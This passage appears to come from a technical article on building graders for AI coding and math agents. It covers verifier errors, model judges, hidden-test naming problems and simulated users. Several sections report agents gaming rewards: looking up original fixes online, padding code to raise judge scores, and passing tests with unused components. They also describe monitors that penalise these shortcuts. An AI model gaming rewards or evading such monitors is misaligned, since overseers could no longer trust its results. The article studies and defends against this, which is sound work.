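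Running a grader on submissions already known to be correct or wrong provides an overall check. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a study of model judges, kept only the CodeContests+ problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of the correct programs and rejected more than 90% of the wrong ones in a pool of such submissions from users. After further filtering, 4,903 problems remained. A checker that accepts only one of several valid answers will usually have a low acceptance rate for correct programs. But the pool can't reveal a mistake that none of its programs triggers, and most tasks taken from GitHub have no such pool.

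### Verifiers for mathematical answers

Researchers have measured the errors of output comparison most thoroughly in mathematics, where training usually relies on programs that compare a model's final answer with a stored one. A widely used example is Math-Verify, from the AI company Hugging Face. These programs parse and compare expressions using hand-written rules, which cover many equivalent forms but miss others, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

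*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, on several models' answers to questions from four training datasets. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. When the verifiers graded one strong model, over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of its correct answers on average and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. The verifiers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

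Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-judge 226,000 answers that another rule-based program, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found that 199 were. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

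The 14% is the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects, and the 38.5% is the share of rejections that are mistakes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a verifier rejects 14% of those and all 200 wrong ones. Then 112 of its 312 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes. The abstract of *TinyV* blurs this distinction by applying the 38% to model-generated responses in general.

False negatives matter in reinforcement learning, where the verifier's verdict is the reward. In the method used in both studies, a model attempts each problem several times. Training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The size of the push is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. With eight attempts, two of them correct, it comes out like this:

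| Verifier's verdict | Push for correct, accepted attempts | Push for correct, rejected attempts | Push for wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both correct attempts | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| Accepts one of them | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both | none | 0 | 0 |

When the verifier accepts only one of two correct attempts, training pushes the model away from the other as if it were wrong. The model then learns the format the verifier accepts along with the mathematics. The model learns nothing from the problem if the verifier rejects both attempts.

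Xu and colleagues observed this loss in training. At an early stage, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems, while the two language models did so on only 35%. About 15% of the problems therefore provided no training signal even though the model being trained had solved them at least once. The loss may be smaller on an ordinary mixture of problems, because the experiment used problems with low recorded pass rates, whose answers are probably harder to verify.

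### Letting a model review the rejections

A rule-based verifier is almost always right when it accepts an answer, so a second check is useful mainly when it rejects one. Huang and colleagues tested a setup that applies the rules first and sends only rejected answers to a small language model, which compares each one with the stored answer and can overturn the rejection.

Their measurements allow a rough calculation. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of correct answers from two strong models. On answers it had rejected, the reviewing model, which had no special training for the job, recovered 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it approved were correct. Of 1,000 answers, suppose 600 are correct:

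| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 552 | almost none |
| Added by the model's review | 24 | 11 |
| Total | 576 | about 11 |

The share of correct answers accepted rises from 92% to 96%, and 98% of all accepted answers are still correct. Huang and colleagues measured a similar result for the combination, a gain of about 3 points with over 98% of the accepted answers correct. A mediocre reviewer does little harm here because it cannot overturn the rules on the 552 answers they accept. It also reads fewer than half of the answers, which keeps costs down.

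They then used both graders to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the review, which added about 26% to the training time. Training for longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap. On a more varied science dataset, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

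The TinyV verifier, a small model trained to detect false negatives, works in the same position. Xu and colleagues report improvements of up to 10%, with the largest on a benchmark they built from answers that are hard to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model verifier matters most when the training data is hard to verify. For plain numerical answers, better parsing rules may be enough.

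### Model judges for code

In coding tasks, the hidden tests serve as the rules. When the rate limiter inside `Session.get` fails them, a model could read the code and overturn the result. This is harder than comparing two formulas, because there is no short correct answer to check the code against. The model analyst in Datacurve's audit made this kind of judgment.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, combined tests with a model judge in a different way. Their judge reads the full record of an agent's work and gives it a score s between 0 and 1, without running anything. The reward for training is then:

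| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tests pass | 1 + s |
| The tests fail | s |
| The agent didn't finish | s − 0.5 |

This narrows the reward gap caused by a false negative but doesn't close it. Suppose the judge gives the `Session.get` solution 0.9 and the submission with the unused `TokenBucket` 0.1. Their rewards are 0.9 and 1.1, so the wrong submission still earns more. The judge's score mostly separates submissions with the same test result, which would get identical rewards from the tests alone.

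The combined reward brought a 30-billion-parameter model to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That difference of 15 tasks out of 500 would be weak evidence by itself, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. These benchmarks have fixed tests too, so a model that learned to write correct code with unexpected names would get no credit for it. The gain therefore shows that the combined reward trains better models, but doesn't measure whether it gives credit for correct work that the tests reject.

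Shum and colleagues also used tests to train the judge. They labelled each training example by whether the submission passed its task's tests, so correct work with an unexpected function name counted as a failure. The judge isn't given the tests, so it can't learn which name each one requires, but it may learn that work that looks correct often fails, and score it too low.

They also found that a judge can be good at picking the best of several submissions and still be useless for training. Two early versions improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they chose among finished attempts, but training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The failed judge was worse at telling good submissions from bad ones in general, and its scores were poorly calibrated. When a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the submissions it scores at 0.9 are correct. In a final training comparison,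 a model trained with a poorly calibrated judge solved 21.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual, while one trained with the good judge alone solved 33.0%.

The judge can also run the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a judge for large projects that agents write from a specification. The judge turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code and writes its own tests. The team compared the judge's scores with the results of each project's original tests on 104 tasks, with up to four submissions per task, and revised the judge's instructions whenever they found a recurring fault.

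| Version | Main fault the revision addressed | How often the judge picked the best submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It read the code without running it | 57.9% |
| 2 | It tested functions but not the whole program | 63.9% |
| 3 | It repaired the code, reused the submission's own tests or excused failures | 62.4% |
| 4 | It read too much irrelevant code | 67.4% |
| 5 | None, only more detailed rules | 59.6% |

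Version 5 suggests that more instructions can make a judge worse, although the drop from version 4 amounts to only about eight tasks.

Excusing failures is the most troubling fault for a tolerant grader. The judge sometimes dismissed a failing test by arguing that the submission's different behaviour was acceptable. A tolerant grader should accept different behaviour when the prompt allows it, but a model that makes this argument too readily accepts wrong work. The judge therefore has to check whether the prompt requires the behaviour the test expects.

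A model can also judge the tasks before training starts. The Qwen Team had a model explore each project, read the tests and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Compared with human labels, the best version of this judge scored 91% on clarity and 81% on the match, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Bad tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it often solved, so some of the tasks that looked hardest were broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

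### Defences for model judges

Training against a model judge turns up inputs that the judge wrongly accepts, so its accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. When Huang and colleagues trained their reviewing model specifically to verify answers, it recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49%, and its approvals became more reliable. But the best score of the model trained with it fell from 57.3% to 55.6%.

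Judges that give a verdict directly, without first writing out their reasoning, were notably more robust to inputs designed to mislead them. A training run that used one as the reward showed no sign of exploitation.

The *Aletheia* results seem to support the opposite conclusion. The judge has to pick the one correct program from two to five candidates, so random guessing would score about 32%. The table shows two versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge that differ in how much reasoning they could write during training.

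| Candidates | Up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | Up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 73.2% | 88.0% |
| Edited to mislead the judge | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of the tests | 54.6% | 66.8% |

Longer reasoning made the judge more accurate and harder to mislead, at more than four times the training cost. This doesn't contradict the result from mathematics, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose the misleading edits in advance, and no model was training against the judge and searching for new ones. The last row is a warning for code graders, since a competent agent's wrong submissions will often be nearly correct. The judge's task was also easier than a grader's, because exactly one candidate was guaranteed to be correct.

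Another defence is to have the judge rely on what a program does instead of how its code looks. For web pages, the Qwen Team had a model plan clicks and other actions, ran them in a real browser, and gave the judge the recording along with the code and a checklist. In training, this judge led to better test scores than judges that saw only code or screenshots. The length of the models' code also stayed stable, while with the other judges, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores.

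The same team also monitored how agents arrived at their results, because a hidden test can't show whether an agent fixed a bug or looked up the original fix online. Their monitor checks the record of commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. After each stage of training, a model reviews a sample of the records and adds new shortcuts to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

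| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The same monitor is used to penalize shortcuts in training and to measure how often they occur, so any shortcut missing from its list counts as honest work. The true rate with the monitor could be higher than 0.56%, and an independent reviewer would have to read a sample of the "clean" passes to find out by how much.

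## Choosing, combining and checking the repairs

A hidden test often depends on several unstated details. The original rate-limiter test, for example, needs a file, a class, an argument name and a method with particular return values. These don't all need the same repair, so choosing a repair for each works better than choosing one for the whole task.

### Four questions about each detail

When a test depends on a detail that the prompt leaves out, the builder can ask:

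1. Would the person who requested the change care about this detail?
2. Can a test check the wanted behaviour without relying on it?
3. Would stating it reveal the design of the reference solution?
4. What would each repair cost?

The first two answers usually decide the outcome.

| | A test can do without the detail | Every test needs the detail |
|---|---|---|
| The requester cares | Do both: state it, and test for it tolerantly | State it |
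| The requester doesn't care | Loosen the grader | State it if it gives little away, otherwise drop the task |

The third question matters mainly in the last cell. The fourth can move a detail from the left column to the right, because a tolerant test that nobody can afford to build is no use. Here are four common cases:

| Detail | Does the requester care? | Can a test do without it? | Does it reveal the design? | Outcome |
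|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of an error message | Rarely | Yes, by checking the type of error | No | Loosen the grader |
| Name of a private helper | No | Usually, by running the whole program | Often | Loosen the grader or drop the task |
| Address of a new public endpoint | Yes | No | No | State it |
| File format that another program reads | Yes | Yes, by having that program read the file | No | Do both |

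For the error message, both repairs take a few minutes. A builder with thousands of tasks may prefer to state the wording in the prompt, since a script can copy it from the test. If a monitoring program searches the logs for that phrase, the exact wording matters to the requester and belongs in the prompt.

A test can avoid relying on the private helper name `parseRpmQfLine` from SWE-Bench Pro by installing a fake `rpm` command. If that test is too much work, the builder has to consider what stating the name in the prompt would reveal. `parseRpmQfLine` reveals only that some function parses a line, so stating it does little harm. `TokenBucket` reveals the algorithm, and if choosing the algorithm is the interesting part of the task, the builder should drop the task.

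A public endpoint is a web address that other programs call. Suppose a change lets customers download an invoice from `/v1/invoices/{id}`. Both the test and the customers need that address, so a prompt without it is incomplete. The same goes for the names of the fields in the reply. But the test should accept the fields in any order, because programs that read the reply normally ignore the order.

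Now suppose an accounting program imports those invoices as a file. A wrong date format would make the import fail, so the prompt should describe the format or point to a sample file in the project. The test can run the import and check which invoices arrive. A character-by-character comparison with a stored file would reject a file that puts quotation marks around every value, even if the accounting program can read it.

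### Separate documents for behaviour and interface

For many tasks, these answers lead to the same combined design. The prompt names the entry point and describes the required behaviour, the tests check that behaviour from outside, and the solver decides everything else. DeepSWE's review rules have a similar aim.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the two kinds of prompt text into separate documents. In each of its 17 tasks, an agent starts with an empty folder and must write a complete program or library modelled on an existing open-source project. A product requirements document describes the behaviour, including boundary cases and failures. An Interface Contract lists the package names, functions, commands, arguments, return types and error types that the tests rely on.

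One task is a library that reads TOML, a format for configuration files. Callers can supply their own converter for numbers with a decimal point, for instance to store 0.1 exactly. This is how the feature appears in each place:

| Place | Content |
|---|---|
| Product requirements | With a converter for exact decimals, `b = 1.0` becomes a decimal and `a = 1` stays an integer. If the converter returns a dictionary or a list, parsing fails with a value error. |
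| Interface Contract | `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)` |
| Hidden tests | They pass Python's `Decimal` as the converter and check that 0.1 becomes exactly `Decimal("0.1")`. |

The solver can write any kind of parser. Without the contract, a solver might call the argument `float_type`, and the test would fail with a TypeError. Many solvers would also never think about a converter that returns a list if they weren't given the requirements.

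The two documents overlap somewhat, because the contract also describes some behaviour, such as the error for input that isn't text. The requirements also list ways to get each feature wrong, such as ignoring the converter or applying it to integers, and these read almost like descriptions of the hidden tests. The prompt therefore reveals little about the design but a lot about what the tests check. Such a prompt suits a benchmark of building software but wouldn't suit one that measures whether agents think of edge cases themselves.

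Language models draft the requirements, the contract and the tests from the original project. Where an original test calls a private helper, the models rewrite it to use the contract instead. The expected values must not come from the submission, so a test of a signing library, for example, calculates the signature independently. Further checks confirm that the requirements, the contract and the tests agree.

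Yang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex passed every hidden test on 15 of the 17 tasks. No combination solved the navigation filter task, but at least one solved each of the other 16. The documents for those 16 therefore contained enough for some agent to pass the tests, between 80 and 585 per task, without a list of internal functions. Remembering the original projects may have helped the agents, because the first 11 tasks come from well-known ones, although Yang and colleagues replaced the names.

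*Repo0* (2026) instead leaves the interface details of individual functions out of the prompt. Two software engineers removed them from descriptions of six Python libraries and kept the functional requirements. The resulting prompts are closer to how a customer would describe a product, but they need a grader that can find the right functions under any name, for example with adapters.

### Four versions of the rate limiter

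In an existing project the contract can be very short, because the solver can look up most names. The combined prompt for the rate limiter has 40 words:

```text
Limit the HTTP client to 5 requests per second. Never send more
than 5 in any one second, and make further requests wait instead
of raising an error. Each Session has this limit by default.
Callers change it with Session(max_per_second=...).
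```

The test runs once with the default limit and once with a limit of 10:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("options, limit", [
    ({}, 5),
    ({"max_per_second": 10}, 10),
])
def test_no_second_exceeds_the_limit(server, options, limit):
    session = Session(**options)
    for _ in range(3 * limit):
        session.get(server.url)
    times = server.arrival_times()
    assert len(times) == 3 * limit
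    assert times[-1] - times[0] < 6
    for earlier, later in zip(times, times[limit:]):
        assert later - earlier > 0.95
```

With a limit of 5, the last two lines compare the first request with the sixth, the second with the seventh, and so on. The two requests in each pair should be at least a second apart, but the test accepts a gap up to 5% shorter to allow for connection delays. A client that sends 6 requests per second leaves only 0.83 seconds between them, so it now fails. The six-second bound rules out a client that is far too slow.

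| Version | Prompt length | Design revealed | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 words | None | Nearly every correct solution, unless the solver guesses the names | A working `TokenBucket` that `Session.get` never uses |
| Fuller prompt | About 80 words | File, class and algorithm | Few | The same unused bucket |
| Behaviour-level test | 9 words | None | A limit that callers have to switch on | A client that sends 6 per second, or a limiter that breaks with several threads |
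| Combined | 40 words | None, only one public argument | Few, mainly on an overloaded machine | A client up to 5% too fast, or a limiter that breaks with several threads |

The combined version takes the most work, partly because the hard cap requires a new reference solution, such as one that puts the window inside `Session.get`. If the original developers wanted an average, the new task is fair but no longer represents their request. Writing "on average" and testing over a longer period would be closer to the original solution.

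### Letting the solver ask

The prompt could also stay short if the solver can ask for missing details. The builder writes an ordinary request for the solver and more specific instructions for a second language model, which acts as a manager. The manager answers a question only if its instructions cover it. The builder can also count how many questions the solver needed.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) and *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) introduce benchmarks of this kind built from existing tasks.

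| | What the answering model knows | What the agent starts with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | The full issue, the developers' discussion and the files to edit | A summary without important details | With questions, the best model reached 89% of its pass rate on the full issue |
| King and Flanigan | The full issue | A short opening request | Without replies, pass rates on 50 tasks fell by 10 to 28 points |
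| Raghavendra and colleagues | The full instructions and interface, with read access to the agent's work | A vague request | The two best models fell from about 50% to 25–27% |

Answers clearly help, but many models don't ask for them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions in their main experiment. When asking was optional, four of the six models went ahead without asking on more than half of the incomplete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when the prompt stressed that success depended on having all the details. Newer models may ask more readily.

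Asking questions is also a poor way to recover arbitrary names. King and Flanigan's answering model is given only the issue, and the issue in pylint-4551 never mentions `get_annotation`, so an agent that asked what to call the function would not get the name. The agent can recover only the text that the benchmark removed from the issue.

Even a better-informed manager can help only if the solver knows what to ask. A solver who puts the limit inside `Session.get` has no reason to ask what a class should be called. The solver has much more reason to ask whether a sixth request should wait or fail, because the code has to do one or the other.

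The manager needs enough information to answer the agent's questions but shouldn't give away the solution. Vijayvargiya and colleagues let agents ask which files to edit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it got this information and 38% of the others. The model decided when to ask, so the two groups of issues may also have differed in other ways, but the answers could easily have given it part of the solution.

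*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) goes further and gives its simulated user the reference solution. Before the agent receives each message, a second model checks whether it is relevant, clear and in character, but not whether it reveals too much. The approach has been piloted on only 11 tasks.

King and Flanigan have the answering model review and revise its own replies. In a sample of 120 dialogues, this raised the share without defects from 82.5% to 97.5%. The human raters checked for invented facts, loss of focus and impossible claims, such as having run code, but not for oversharing. The model can't reveal the tests or the solution because it never receives them, which is a stronger protection than self-review.

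Raghavendra and colleagues use detailed rules to control what their simulated user reveals and when. The user opens with a vague request, waits for an implementation and then corrects one thing at a time. It gives the exact form of public functions and fields but leaves internal names and file layout to the agent. If the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the user answers only one. The user doesn't know the hidden tests.

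These rules can also lead to undersharing. GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs, and about 12% of its labels were for requirements the user never mentioned. In one run, the user asked for a function `check_cover_url_host` with two arguments, but the tests also called it with one. The agent could not have known this, so the short prompt produced another false negative.

The drop to 25–27% therefore reflects more than how well agents discover what users want. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a plainer simulated user, which tends to give all the information at once. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with that user, compared with 48.0% and 50.7% with the original prompt. So most of the drop occurred even without slow disclosure. The user may have left out or reworded exact details, or the longer process may have caused more mistakes.

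Scores also depend on which model answers the agent's questions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the 75 tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. A leaderboard that allows questions should therefore use the same answering model for everyone and check how consistently it answers. *SWE-Together* (2026) measures whether its simulated user communicates the same intentions in every run. It replays real users' messages in their original order, which limits oversharing but leaves the simulated user unable to answer new questions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) generates replies from the user's recorded intentions and conditions, so its simulated user can respond when an agent takes a different path.

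A stricter design would store the permitted answers in advance. The manager only chooses one, and a program sends it word for word:

| If the solver asks about | Send |
|---|---|
| Bursts | Never more than 5 requests in any one second. |
| A sixth request | Make it wait. |
| How callers set the limit | `Session(max_per_second=...)` |
| Classes, files or algorithms | Your choice. |

The manager can still choose the wrong row, but it can't invent a requirement or describe the reference solution. The builder can also count the facts revealed instead of the questions, which avoids having to decide how many questions a long message contains.

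### Running correct and wrong solutions

Whichever repair the builder chooses, the finished grader needs a trial on varied correct solutions and deliberately wrong ones:

1. Give the final prompt to several models or developers, and ask some of them for a particular design.
2. Have a reviewer identify the correct solutions without looking at the test results.
3. Break some correct solutions on purpose, and add shortcuts such as an unused limiter.
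4. Run everything through the grader, more than once if timing matters.
5. Review every correct solution that fails and every wrong one that passes.

The correct solutions need to differ in ways that could affect whether the grader accepts them. Solutions written for the fuller rate-limiter prompt would all contain a `TokenBucket`, so they couldn't show whether the grader accepts anything else. A better set would include solutions that use a window, evenly spaced requests or a separate queue.

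If the grader accepts all 20 of 20 independent correct solutions, the 95% upper bound on its false-negative rate is still about 14%. If it accepts all 60 of 60, the bound falls to about 5%. Small variations on one model's answer don't count as independent.

A well-chosen wrong solution can improve the test. Suppose a limiter starts a counter with the first request and resets it every second. The combined test passes it, because under steady load the limiter sends five requests, waits a second and sends five more. Now let the test send one request, pause for 0.9 seconds and then try nine more:

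| Request | Correct window | Faulty counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 0.0 s |
| 2–5 | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 6 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 7–10 | 1.9 s | 1.0 s |

The faulty counter sends nine requests within a tenth of a second. Adding this pattern to the test catches the fault without restricting the solver's design.

Yang and colleagues used a similar process on Zero2Repo. In each round a strong agent solved the task, and the documents were reviewed to check that they stated every tested behaviour. The team then tried broken versions of the passing solution, empty folders and forbidden shortcuts. This uncovered a test suite that accepted a violation of a stated rule and a software environment that already contained the library the agent was supposed to write. The first 11 tasks needed between one and four rounds each, and the team spends one or two hours inspecting each task.

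Failures by strong agents are worth reviewing even after release. On a Zero2Repo task about YAML files, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in another harness both passed 505 of 507 tests. If they failed the same two, a reviewer should check whether the documents specify the behavior those tests expect. Three other combinations of model and harness passed all 507, which shows that the task is solvable but not that the documents state every rule, since an agent can guess an unstated rule correctly. Yang and colleagues haven't published results for individual tests, so outsiders would have to rerun the submissions to see whether the failures match.

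### From a measured pass rate to a true one

Reviewing a sample of results also shows how far a benchmark's score is from the truth. If all the quantities are shares of all trials, then:

measured pass rate = true pass rate − false negatives + false positives

With Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 24% false negatives and 8% false positives, a measured pass rate of 45% gives:

true pass rate = 45% + 24% − 8% = 61%

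The grader then rejects 24 of every 61 correct solutions, or 39%.

VentureBeat's wording could also mean that the grader rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts about 8% of wrong ones. On that reading, the true pass rate *t* would satisfy 0.45 = 0.76*t* + 0.08(1 − *t*), which gives about 54%. Anyone who publishes such figures should state what they are a percentage of.

The correction also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If a quarter of the supposed false negatives were in fact wrong solutions, the share of false negatives would fall from 24% to 18% and the true pass rate from 61% to 55%.

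A builder can estimate both kinds of error without reviewing every trial. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 of the failures and finds 22 correct solutions, then reads 50 of the passes and finds 9 wrong ones:

| | Share of all trials | Errors in the sample | Estimated share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 55% | 22 of 50 | 24% false negatives |
| Passes | 45% | 9 of 50 | 8% false positives |

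The estimate is again 61%, but sampling alone gives it a margin of about 9 points either way. The samples should also cover many tasks, because one faulty test can produce the same error repeatedly.

Each model needs its own correction. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 61% and a false positive rate of 8%, but one has memorized the original function names, so its false negative rate is only 10%. It would score 59% and the other 45%, entirely because of grader errors.

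### Training and evaluation

In an evaluation, false negatives and false positives can cancel out. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of trials and wrongly accepts another 10%, the overall pass rate is still correct. In training, the same errors would make a fifth of the rewards wrong, and a model can learn to exploit a false positive that it encounters repeatedly.

An evaluation usually has few enough tasks to justify behaviour-level tests and human review. It also needs a stable prompt, because if an interface is added to the prompt later, new scores can't be compared with old ones. How much behaviour the prompt specifies should depend on whether the score is meant to measure the ability to implement a request or to clarify a vague one.

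Dropping faulty tasks makes an evaluation only slightly less precise. If OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro is right, removing the broken tasks would leave about 510 of the 731 public ones, and the margin of error on a score of 50% would grow from 3.6 to 4.3 points. Identifying the faulty tasks is a harder problem, since OpenAI's two reviews flagged different numbers of them. Removal may also change the mix of tasks, because new features are more likely than small bug fixes to introduce names that the prompt omits.

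A training set of 30,000 tasks needs repairs that take less human work. Automatic interface extraction can supply the missing names, and a model can loosen the strictest tests. The builder can drop doubtful tasks more freely, although dropping every task with a new public interface would leave the trained model without practice at building one. Human review is most useful on a random sample and on tasks that strong models never solve.

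Training rewards also need care when a task has hundreds of tests. Zero2Repo gives credit only if all of them pass. If each test in a 388-test task had a one in a thousand chance of containing a hidden requirement, independently of the others, about a third of such tasks would be unfair. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that misses one rule gets the same zero as one that never submits anything, and they suggest additional diagnostic rewards to distinguish the two. Partial credit for passed tests would also reduce the effect of a single unfair test, but it could reward software that doesn't work as a whole.

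A model that always sees the interface during training may come to depend on it. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from agents trained on recordings of earlier runs. It scores how strongly agents rely on the wording of an environment's commands. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, two agents trained this way scored 15.5 and 9.9, while two models without that training scored about 1. The gap was much smaller or absent in the other four environments compared. The trained and untrained agents were also different models, and a game's commands aren't the same as the function names in a hidden test.

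A builder can reduce the risk by varying the prompts. Some could include the full interface, some only the entry point and the behaviour, and some a vague request and a manager the model can question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) could help with the last kind, because it measures how much different types of missing information affect success and uses the results to train models to ask. The grader has to accept every solution that fits the prompt the model saw. If a builder hides the name `TokenBucket` in half of the training prompts but keeps the original test, the training mostly rewards the model for guessing the name.

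To test whether varied prompts help, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the interface always specified in the prompt and one with it specified half the time. Both copies would then attempt new tasks with and without a specified interface, and a tolerant grader would judge all the results. If the first copy's score dropped more when the interface was left out, that would be direct evidence that it had learned to depend on having the interface specified.
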